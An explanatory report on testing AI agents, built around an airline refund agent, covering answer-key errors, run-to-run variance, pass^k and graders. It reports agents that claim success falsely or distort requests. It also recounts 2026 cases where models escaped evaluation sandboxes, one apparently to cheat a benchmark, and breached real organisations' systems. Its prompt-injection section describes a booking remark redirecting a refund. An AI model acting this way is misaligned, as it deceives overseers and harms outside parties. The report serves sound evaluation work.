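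The simulated customer is another source of error. An agent that handles carefully written requests may still fail on vague ones, a problem Lorica compares to testing a medical device meant for patients only on trained nurses. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tries to make the customers more realistic by giving them emotions, in ten settings including an airline. It also shows how much checking a simulation needs. The researchers replayed the reference solutions automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, finding 101 that needed correction. For some tasks that every model had failed in every trial, a person operated the tools to confirm that a solution was possible.

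*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that there is no widely accepted standard for how many scenarios are enough, and that teams rely on their own judgement. A reasonable minimum for the airline would be to test each rule from both sides, for example with refunds of 499 and 501 euros. The team should also keep some scenarios away from the people improving the agent, who may otherwise gradually fit it to the tests.

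### Faults and hostile text

Simulated tools usually behave better than real ones. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested agents on 86 functions with realistic complications, such as odd formatting rules, confusingly similar names, advertisements among the results and cryptic error codes. Irrelevant information did the most harm, reducing the performance of strong models by 27.3% on average. When several complications accumulated, performance fell by up to 63.2%. When models could not complete a task, they sometimes distorted the user's request and reported success.

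Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and separately changed the names and formats the tools used. Most of their 15 models coped well with both. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the results don't conflict. The type of problem may also matter, because an advertisement in a list of results looks like an answer, which makes it harder to recognise as a problem than an error message.

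Fault injection takes little extra work once a simulation exists, but the details of each fault matter. Retrying is right if the payment service timed out before issuing a refund but risks a second refund if it timed out afterwards, and the agent sees the same error in both cases. A team that tests only the first kind of timeout would reward an agent for retrying immediately, when the agent should first check whether the refund went through. Fault injection also tests only the faults that the team thought of.

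Outsiders can also cause trouble deliberately. An agent reads text they have written and may follow instructions in it as if they were its own, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. For example, a travel agency's remark on a booking might contain an instruction to send the refund to a different account. *Unsafe Only in Combination* argues that testing each part separately misses this danger. An untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends things out may each be useful alone, but together they allow data theft or unauthorised actions.

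The paper proposes running versions of a test that differ only in which of these parts they include. The airline could place the same hostile remark in a booking and compare an agent that can make payments with one that can only read. Such tests require someone who knows how attackers work, and passing them is weak evidence that an agent would resist attacks nobody has tried yet. They also seem to be rare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience or similar requirements.

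### When the answer key is wrong

A simulated airline can contain mistakes, and the best-documented examples come from τ-bench. In one of its airline tasks, the agent could issue a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the booking. The customer wanted neither, so the agent should not have issued a certificate. But Cuadron and colleagues found that the answer key included one for $150, so an agent had to break the policy to pass.

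Rabanser and colleagues credit that team with finding errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public site that compares agents, some answer keys contained wrong passenger details or contradicted the policy, some tasks were ambiguous, and others required actions on dates that had already passed. In the worst case, an agent that handled every customer correctly would fail all 24 tasks and score 52%.

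When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 clean tasks, accuracy rose substantially for all agents. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, which makes sense because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency from run to run and robustness to disturbances did not reliably improve. Some of the accuracy gain could have come from the dropped tasks being harder. Cuadron and colleagues avoided that problem by repairing the tasks instead of removing them, and released the result as τ-Bench Verified.

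The newer τ²-bench has similar faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of the others. The agent made all the right changes and added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed because the answer key required 1,628, which included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

Reviewers can find many such errors by reading failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares manual reviews of the τ-bench airline tasks with reviews by two language models. The models received the transcript, policy and answer key for a failed run and had to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. Using models saves labour, but the procedure stops when it reaches a run that passed, so it can't find tasks that an incompetent agent would pass.

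### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on the language model GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

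The researchers set two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent succeeded. They built a checklist from these conditions and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated the first condition, and seven violated the second. Under the checklist, testers should also clear out anything left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment so that others can reproduce the results. In a refund test, for example, a payment left over from yesterday could make today's correct refund look like a duplicate.

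The problem with refusals persists in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *Veritas* (2026), which examines the programs that grade agents, reports that the reference solution changes nothing in the database on 24 of the airline tasks, so the grader can't distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing. (This count is separate from the 24 tasks with errors in τ-bench.)

The airline can fix this by requiring an unchanged database and also requiring the agent to look up the booking and explain why the customer isn't entitled to a refund. The team can then test the grading with deliberately bad agents, including one that does nothing, one that hands every case to a clerk and one that pays whatever the customer asks for. If one passes a case it hasn't handled, the grading needs to be fixed.

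The team should also run the reference solution, which ought to pass. *Veritas* reports such a check on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The reference solution failed on 22 tasks, runs on 10 more produced no verdict, and one environment could not be built. The paper classes these as failures of the researchers' own setup, so they aren't evidence that half of Terminal-Bench is broken. But moving a test to new machines can break it, and an agent's score on it would then be meaningless.

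### Tests that reached real organisations

All these tests assume that the agent's actions stay inside the test environment. In 2026 that assumption failed at two leading AI companies, in cases that Krentsel and colleagues summarise. During an evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark in July, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By their account the model was looking for the benchmark's reference solutions, and a forensic analysis called this "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

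On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that in three of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, Claude models doing security exercises had reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured environment and accessed production systems at three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The breaches occurred in about one run in 47,000, so a team that read a few hundred transcripts would probably have found none.

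Anthropic described its case as "closer to a harness and operational failure than an AI model alignment failure". Independent analysts also pointed to outgoing connections and exposed credentials that ordinary security practice should have eliminated. Krentsel and colleagues agree that blocking both would have contained the incidents, but they also fault the Claude models for carrying on despite evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in not blaming its model, although its explanation still leaves the company and its partner responsible for the setup. The evaluators had also reduced the models' built-in safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a released model would do the same.

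The two explanations are compatible, and the paper's remedies address both. Evaluators should check that the environment is isolated before the run, block every outgoing connection they have not expressly allowed, and keep production credentials out of the agent's reach. The agent should be required to stop and alert someone when its environment contradicts its instructions, and a monitor should watch for such contradictions. The refund agent's specification includes a stopping rule for this reason, but the rule is only a backup because the agent may not notice the contradiction.

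An airline's tests could cause harm without any hacking if the team copies the test environment from the live system, because the copy may contain a working payment key and real customers' email addresses. A thousand practice refunds would then pay out real money and send a thousand confusing emails. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the live payment and email services from inside the test environment and confirm that both attempts fail.

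## Measuring consistency with repeated runs

Running each task once gives an unreliable score, even with a sound test environment and a correct answer key. The refund agent may pay a customer correctly in one run and refuse her a refund in the next, although nothing about her booking has changed, and a single run records only one of those outcomes. By contrast, the airline's email classifier gives the same email the same label every time, so testing it twice on the same thousand emails would add nothing.

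### How far a score moves by chance

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for agents to fix. The study tested all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each through the 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of an agent's ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview scored 28.8% in one round and 32.4% in another. If a developer had made a change that had no effect between those two rounds, they could have reported a 3.6-point gain.

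Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in scores, compared with the recommended settings, for any of the six pairings of model and harness. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be identical. Yet Qwen3-32B, for example, ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero in one harness.

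Part of the cause is rounding. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can determine which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

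Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. In one harness, it cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, though it made no significant difference to the stronger Devstral-2. Many reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, an agent's results could vary because its environment changes. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list slow services, rate limits and retry rules among the other sources of variation in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*.

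### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times from a fresh start. pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the figure for a whole test set is the average over its tasks. (The second formula looks like p^n from the discussion of steps, but it multiplies whole runs.)

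A programmer who can test five attempted fixes and keep one that works should look at pass@5. The airline should look at pass^5, the chance that five customers with the same case all get the right refund, because it can't issue a refund five times and keep the best result.

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one refund case. The formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use estimates pass^5 as the fraction of all possible sets of five of those runs that contain only successes, which is 56 of 252, or 22%. This estimate is unbiased. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power is simpler and gives 0.8^5, or 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. If the true p is 0.8, the true pass^5 is 33%, but estimates made this way from ten runs average 41%.

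In the paper's data, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average in its better harness, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, its pass^5 would be about 10%. The measured figure is much higher because the model solved many tasks almost every time and others almost never.

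### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on each task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. Each task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, the request scores 0.04.

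Running each task once gives both agents a score of about 80%, but they need different treatment. The airline can look for what B's failed cases have in common and send similar cases to a clerk, provided it can recognise them when they arrive. A could pass or fail any case, so the airline can't tell which ones to send. But consistency alone doesn't make an agent good, since B fails the same customers every time, and an agent that failed every task would also score 1 for consistency.

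Real agents fall between the two. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from Rabanser's group, reports that the model succeeded 79.5% of the time with an outcome consistency of 0.829, so it is much more like B than A. The score slightly overstates the model's consistency because five runs are too few to reveal all of an agent's inconsistency. Agent A, for example, would score about 0.49 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0.36.

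### More cases or more runs

Suppose the airline runs 50 refund cases five times each and 80% of the 250 runs succeed. If all the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. For agent A this is right. For agent B, the second to fifth runs of a case only repeat the first, so the airline has learned as much as it would from 50 runs.

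The within-task correlation, ρ, describes where an agent lies between these extremes. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. It is 0 for A and 1 for B. With n tasks and T runs of each, the results are worth

1 / (ρ/n + (1 − ρ)/(nT))

independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, the airline's 250 runs are worth 1 / (0.5/50 + 0.5/250), or about 83, and the margin grows to nearly 9 points.

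A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on browsing the web, reading files and calculating. They found correlations from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. GPT-5.5's τ-bench figures imply roughly 0.67. The margin is still easy to get wrong. The first standard-error formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper divides by the total number of runs and would give the airline a margin of 5 points, while the paper's later breakdown of the variance gives nearly 9.

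No matter how many times a team repeated the same 50 cases, the margin would not fall below about 8 points. Running 250 different cases once each would bring it down to 5. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding tasks before adding runs when estimating the average. But a team can't distinguish A from B by running each case only once. In their experiments, Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of the correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured tasks and took at least 32 on complex reasoning. A team with a fixed budget could run every case once or twice and a small, varied subset thirty times.

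They also propose the correlation itself as a measure of reliability, which seems riskier. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task is very reliable, but its correlation is zero because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks.

### Which success rate?

The right margin also depends on what the airline wants to know. In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that a single score often doesn't distinguish. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

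For the airline's 50 cases, benchmark accuracy has a margin of only about 3.5 points, because the cases are fixed and only the variation between runs adds uncertainty. Generalized accuracy has a margin of nearly 9 points. It is the better measure for a decision about real customers, though this still depends on the 50 cases being a fair sample of customers' requests.

The report recommends a statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the method often gave narrower margins of error on data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates inconsistency from difficulty. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and another set about logical fallacies, but they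 were more consistent from run to run on the table problems. The data came from question-answering tests, so the gain in precision may differ for agents.

### Comparing two versions

Teams often want to know only whether a change helped. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, scores on the 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 rounds of each version, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

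With 50 cases, each of the airline's rounds would be noisier, so it would need roughly ten times as many rounds. The total would be the same, about 4,500 individual runs per version to detect a 2-point gain on those cases.

Testing both versions on the same cases helps, because hard cases then count against both. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest McNemar's test, which ignores the cases where the versions agree. Suppose each version runs once on the 50 cases, and the new one fixes 8 failures but breaks 3 cases that used to work (illustrative numbers). The test statistic is

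(|8 − 3| − 1)² / (8 + 3) ≈ 1.5

and it would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The score has risen by 10 points, and chance could still easily explain it.

### Rare harm

An average barely reflects a failure that happens once in a thousand refunds, such as paying an impostor. If a harm has probability q in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/q, so after n runs without the harm, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it gave the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean tests for a rate below 1 in 1,000. A team that plans to tolerate one failure needs about 4,700 tests.

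The 3,000 runs have to be independent, but runs of the same case are not. If the agent either always or never pays the impostor in a given case, 60 clean runs of each of 50 cases show only that it pays in fewer than about 6% of cases.

The test cases also have to include enough impostors. If 1 customer in 100 is an impostor, 3,000 randomly chosen refunds contain about 30 impostors, and 30 clean results show only that the agent pays fewer than 1 impostor in 10. The airline would do better to write 3,000 varied cases that all involve an impostor. If the agent refuses every one, it pays fewer than 1 impostor in 1,000, which means that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all customers are impostors who get paid. This is a form of accelerated testing, in which testers make conditions harsher than normal to find rare, severe failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) carries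 the method over from older engineering fields. The calculation assumes that the airline has guessed correctly how common impostors are, and that the invented ones are as convincing as the real ones.

Pan and colleagues also warn that failures counted in live use can be turned into a rate only if the total number of cases is known. If the airline finds five wrongful payments in a month, it also needs to know how many refunds the agent handled to calculate the error rate. Published accounts of AI incidents rarely include that total.

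### When a run takes hours

Bjarnason and colleagues' runs averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls each. At that size, 3,000 runs would use about 1.3 billion tokens. How long they take depends on the task. If each run processes a refund in two minutes, 3,000 runs take 100 hours one after another, or an hour on 100 copies of the test environment. For software projects that take eight hours each, the same number of runs takes 1,000 days, or ten days on 100 copies. The team may have to start again when a new version of the model is released.

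Mustahsan and colleagues cut their runs per question from 64 to 8 for a model that does lengthy research, because of the cost. An agent that causes harm in 1% of runs will probably do so within the first 300, so teams can reject it fairly early, but it takes thousands of runs to show that a good agent rarely causes harm. For long tasks, most teams won't be able to show this by repetition alone and will have to rely more on limits outside the model, such as a payment service that refuses large refunds.

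Because repeated runs cost money, people also disagree about whether testing guidance should require them. NIST has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from Rabanser's group, objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. This seems right for an agent that acts without human review, although a fixed number such as five would be too many for some purposes and far too few to detect rare harm.

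### Reliability across fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from average success. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, then tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench, with temperature set to zero where possible.

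| Dimension | What the researchers did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task under identical conditions | Average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Success under the change ÷ normal success, at most 1, averaged over the three changes |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, c, and compared this with the result, y (1 or 0) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
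| Safety | Had a language model read each trajectory for broken rules | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity) |

Trajectory consistency compares how often each kind of action appears in different runs, and compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Resource consistency falls as time, cost and the number of calls vary more between runs. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

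Even a high safety score can obscure how often violations occur and how severe they are. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.962 on the airline tasks, but that score reflects violations in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Both components are estimates because judge models make mistakes.

Over two years of releases, average success rose steadily, but overall reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration clearly improved. When a recent model reports 80% confidence, its actual success rate is closer to 80% than an older model's was. Most models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also committed violations less often, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

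Consistency barely changed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

As noted earlier, failing tools and changed formats had little effect on most models' performance, but some models did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions to include typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Models were also poor at identifying which of their own results were wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted errors no better than chance, so the airline can't yet rely on the agent to hand over cases when its confidence is low.

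The formula may explain part of the flat trend in consistency. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on every task, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, because it used to fail consistently. The score is therefore less independent of capability than intended, especially on a hard benchmark where many tasks are moving from impossible to possible. pass^k doesn't have this problem, because higher success rates on tasks can only raise it.

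### Would better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is distinct from capability because two agents with the same average score below 100% can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model which always succeeds is consistent by definition, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

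The reply holds for agents A and B, but it weakens as accuracy rises. At 80% average success, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99%, it is at least 0.96, and pass^5 is at least 95%. An airline whose agent really succeeded 99% of the time would learn little more from measuring outcome consistency. It would still need to know how severe the failures are, because the remaining 1% could be misspelt confirmations or payments to thieves. It would also need to know whether the success rate holds when the wording changes or a tool fails.

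Another objection is that some users don't want consistency. For example, a tool for generating ideas should not produce the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out any dimension that conflicts with an agent's purpose. The airline might reasonably ignore the order in which its agent looks things up, as long as the agent always checks identity before the payment.

The study's main limits are that it uses only two benchmarks and runs each with a single harness. A different harness could change the ranking of the models, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample by the arithmetic above. The researchers also say that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best results. The study is more useful to the airline as a list of things to measure on the airline's own refund cases than as a guide to which model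 to buy.

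## Grading the result and the path to it

If the airline runs a refund case thirty times, someone or something has to mark each of the thirty trajectories as a success or a failure. If the marking ignores the identity check, the airline gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The email classifier doesn't have this problem, because a program can compare each output with a stored label.

### What counts as a correct run

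An oracle is whatever decides whether a behaviour is correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes correctness for an agent as "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can have many acceptable responses, and which are acceptable may depend on who is asking. The oracle therefore has to recognise acceptable trajectories that nobody has listed.

Checking only the result is easier, but it passes the refund run that skipped the identity check and misses a breach that the agent later reverses. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent makes a $60 payment, which empties the account, but later refunds bring the balance back above $20, so the closing balance doesn't show the breach.

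Some harm doesn't show up in the database. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute about a bank transaction. If the bank wants a spoken complaint confirmed in writing, US rules require it to tell the customer so and to give an address. Only one of the agents does this, so the other agent's customer may never send the letter, even though the two filed disputes are identical.

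The database can also be wrong when the agent's message looks right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) quotes an airline agent telling a customer that a $686 refund had gone to her card, when the database had no record of the refund.

Zhao and colleagues therefore grade the whole history of a run, τ, which includes every event and the state of the business after it:

Success(τ) = G(τ) and P(τ) and F(τ)

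G checks that the agent achieved the goal, P checks that it followed the rules along the way, and F checks that it didn't change anything protected. For the refund agent, G requires a 360-euro refund to the original card, P requires an identity check before the payment, and F requires that nobody else's booking has changed. A good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another.

### Four graders for one refund

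The airline could grade the refund run that skipped the identity check in four ways.

| Grader | What it examines | Verdict on this run | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The database after the run | Pass | Misses forbidden paths |
| Rules over the trajectory | Logged actions and their order | Fail | Misses faults nobody listed, or rejects a harmless variation |
| LLM judge | The transcript and written criteria | Depends on the criteria | Accepts a claim without evidence |
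| Expert reader | Anything in the record | Fail, if the reader knows the rule | Slow, and experts disagree |

Final-state checks take few resources to run and can be very accurate about what they cover. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human reviewers on 120 computer tasks. Programs that inspected the application's state matched the reviewers' judgments on 113 tasks, while a language model using the agent's record and screenshots matched them on 95. The language model matched fewer partly because the evidence was often in a log or file that never appeared on the screen all at once.

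The airline can also record some of the path in the final state. If the identity service writes a timestamped record after each successful verification, the final-state check can look for a record dated before the payment.

Rules over the trajectory catch the missing identity check, but they are poor at grading language. A program can confirm that the agent sent a message, but it can't easily tell whether the message explained the 60-euro deduction clearly or promised something the airline doesn't offer. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work, can try to check both the steps and the language. It would probably pass the refund run if asked whether the customer got what she wanted, but it would have a better chance of catching the missing check if asked to find the identity tool's confirmation before the payment.

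Expert readers usually provide the standard for judging the other graders, but they are not perfectly consistent. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled runs by web-browsing agents, and a second expert who relabelled one batch agreed with the first labels on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. Experts are also slow. At five minutes a run, an expert would need 250 hours to grade 3,000 refunds.

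Most teams will need a mixture of coded rules and LLM judging. Yu and colleagues use rules to check order and permissions and an LLM judge to check language, and a run has to pass both.

### Allowing more than one route

One way to grade a path is to record a good run and require later runs to match it. But like any test that requires one exact sequence, this fails an agent for harmless differences, and even for finding a shorter path.

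The usual answer is to specify what must happen, what must not happen and the few cases where order matters. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), whose tasks include payments, does this with separate checks on actions, their arguments, their order, the reply, the final state and forbidden actions. A run must pass every check that applies to its task. Zhao and colleagues record a reference run for each task, but only to prove that the task is possible.

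For the refund agent, the identity rule could be:

For every payment at step t, there is an earlier step u < t at which the identity tool confirmed the same customer.

The rule needs careful wording. If it only required a call to the identity tool, an agent could call it, receive "not confirmed" and pay the refund anyway without breaking the rule. If it left out "the same customer", a check on one passenger would satisfy the rule for a refund to another.

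To test their rules, Zhao and colleagues wrote valid runs that took different routes, which the grader should accept, and runs that each broke a particular requirement, which it should reject. The airline could do the same with a few dozen short, hand-written runs. This would take little work and would expose both loopholes in the identity rule.

A team might also ask a coding assistant to write the checks. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried this for 20 agents in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. The assistants sometimes planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords. A check that counts the word "verified" would pass the refund run if the agent used that word in its message. When the researchers supplied detailed instructions, templates and current documentation, the share of evaluations that worked and gave meaningful results the first time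 rose from 17.5% to 65%.

Even well-tested rules can distort a comparison. In *CXBench*, the harness normally submits a form after the customer confirms it. Under this setup, GPT-5.4 passed both the outcome and the process checks in 20.83% of its runs. When the agent was allowed to submit forms itself, its pass rate was 0.83%. Nearly all of that drop came from checks on the submission procedure. Without those checks, the pass rate was 18.33%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

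### How often a good result hides a broken rule

Three recent benchmarks report how many runs reach the right result by breaking a rule. *BizAgentBench* has 50 long tasks based on a payments company's workflows. *CXBench* has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench. The table shows the share of runs with the right result that failed once the researchers counted rule violations.

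| Benchmark | Agent's model | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| *BizAgentBench* | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 32 |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 5 of 97 (5%) |
| *BizAgentBench* | Qwen3.8-27B | 14 of 63 (22%) |
| *Beyond Task Completion*, airline | GPT-5 | about 27% |
| *Beyond Task Completion*, airline | Mistral | about 78% |
| *CXBench* | Seven models together | 466 of 582 (80%) |

Some of this spread comes from the models, and stronger ones seem to break fewer rules on the way to a correct result, but the rules themselves matter at least as much. *CXBench* fails a run for any violation, however minor, and many of its rules require the agent to tell the customer something. In 329 of the 466 cases, an LLM judge was the only grader to find a violation. The coded rules alone would have rejected 137 of the 582 successes, or 24%.

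*BizAgentBench* also counts some harmless violations. In eight of Qwen's 14 cases, the agent tried to act before getting approval and the system refused. An airline would still want to know about those attempts. Four of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's five cases were more serious, because the agent took an account below its required reserve before restoring the balance.

The first row shows no violations in 32 successes, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, so the row isn't evidence that outcome checks are enough for the best models. An airline also can't apply a violation rate measured under another company's rules to its own, so it has to write its rules first and then count violations.

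### Judges that accept confident text

LLM judges are attractive because they can grade a run without anyone writing a program to check the task. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues tested how well they do this, using 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models and covering 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts decided whether each run had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether the agent had got stuck repeating itself. The researchers compared the experts' answers with those of 12 LLM judges.

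No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed in the experts' view. The benchmarks' own coded checks had a better precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One check rejected the answer "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name. Many of these older checks compared text, whereas *OpenComputer* inspected the state of the application, which may explain why the two results look like opposites. How a team writes its checks seems to matter more than whether the checks use code.

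Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The coded checks and a judge based on GPT-4o both ranked Qwen higher.

Judges were much worse at spotting side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time. The models in this study are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current judges, but the study's examples of errors are more useful. In one, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

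Advani studied this problem on a larger scale, using 9,876 runs from τ²-bench. He called a run a false success if the agent claimed to have finished but the benchmark recorded a failure. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system.

He then asked five judge models to tell false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. He measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification or with the agent's closing message removed. Judges gave much higher completion ratings to runs containing phrases like "successfully updated", whether or not the update had happened. A simple classifier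 based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

The study has some weaknesses. τ²-bench contains wrong answer keys, so a few of the "false" claims may have been true. None of the five judge models is among today's strongest. The word-frequency classifier was trained on these particular agents and might fail on one with a different style. Advani recommends using such classifiers to decide which runs people should review, which seems sensible. For refunds, an even simpler check is to have a program look for the payment in the log whenever the agent writes that it has paid.

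Some evidence is more favourable to judges. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally recognise a false claim of success from the agent's tool calls. For example, it detected that an agent had not fully carried out an instruction to send a new employee a welcome email with the handbook attached. The record of the call shows such an omission, so the judge needed no knowledge of the outside world. The paper's claim is a general remark with examples, and Advani's judges also had access to tool outputs, so it doesn't refute his result.

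*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge that sees only a transcript often lacks the evidence it needs and should be able to query the environment. The airline could give its judge read-only access to bookings and payments. That should help the judge catch false claims, but it would then be an agent too and could look in the wrong place. The judge in *OpenComputer* could ask for more screenshots and still did worse than checks written in code.

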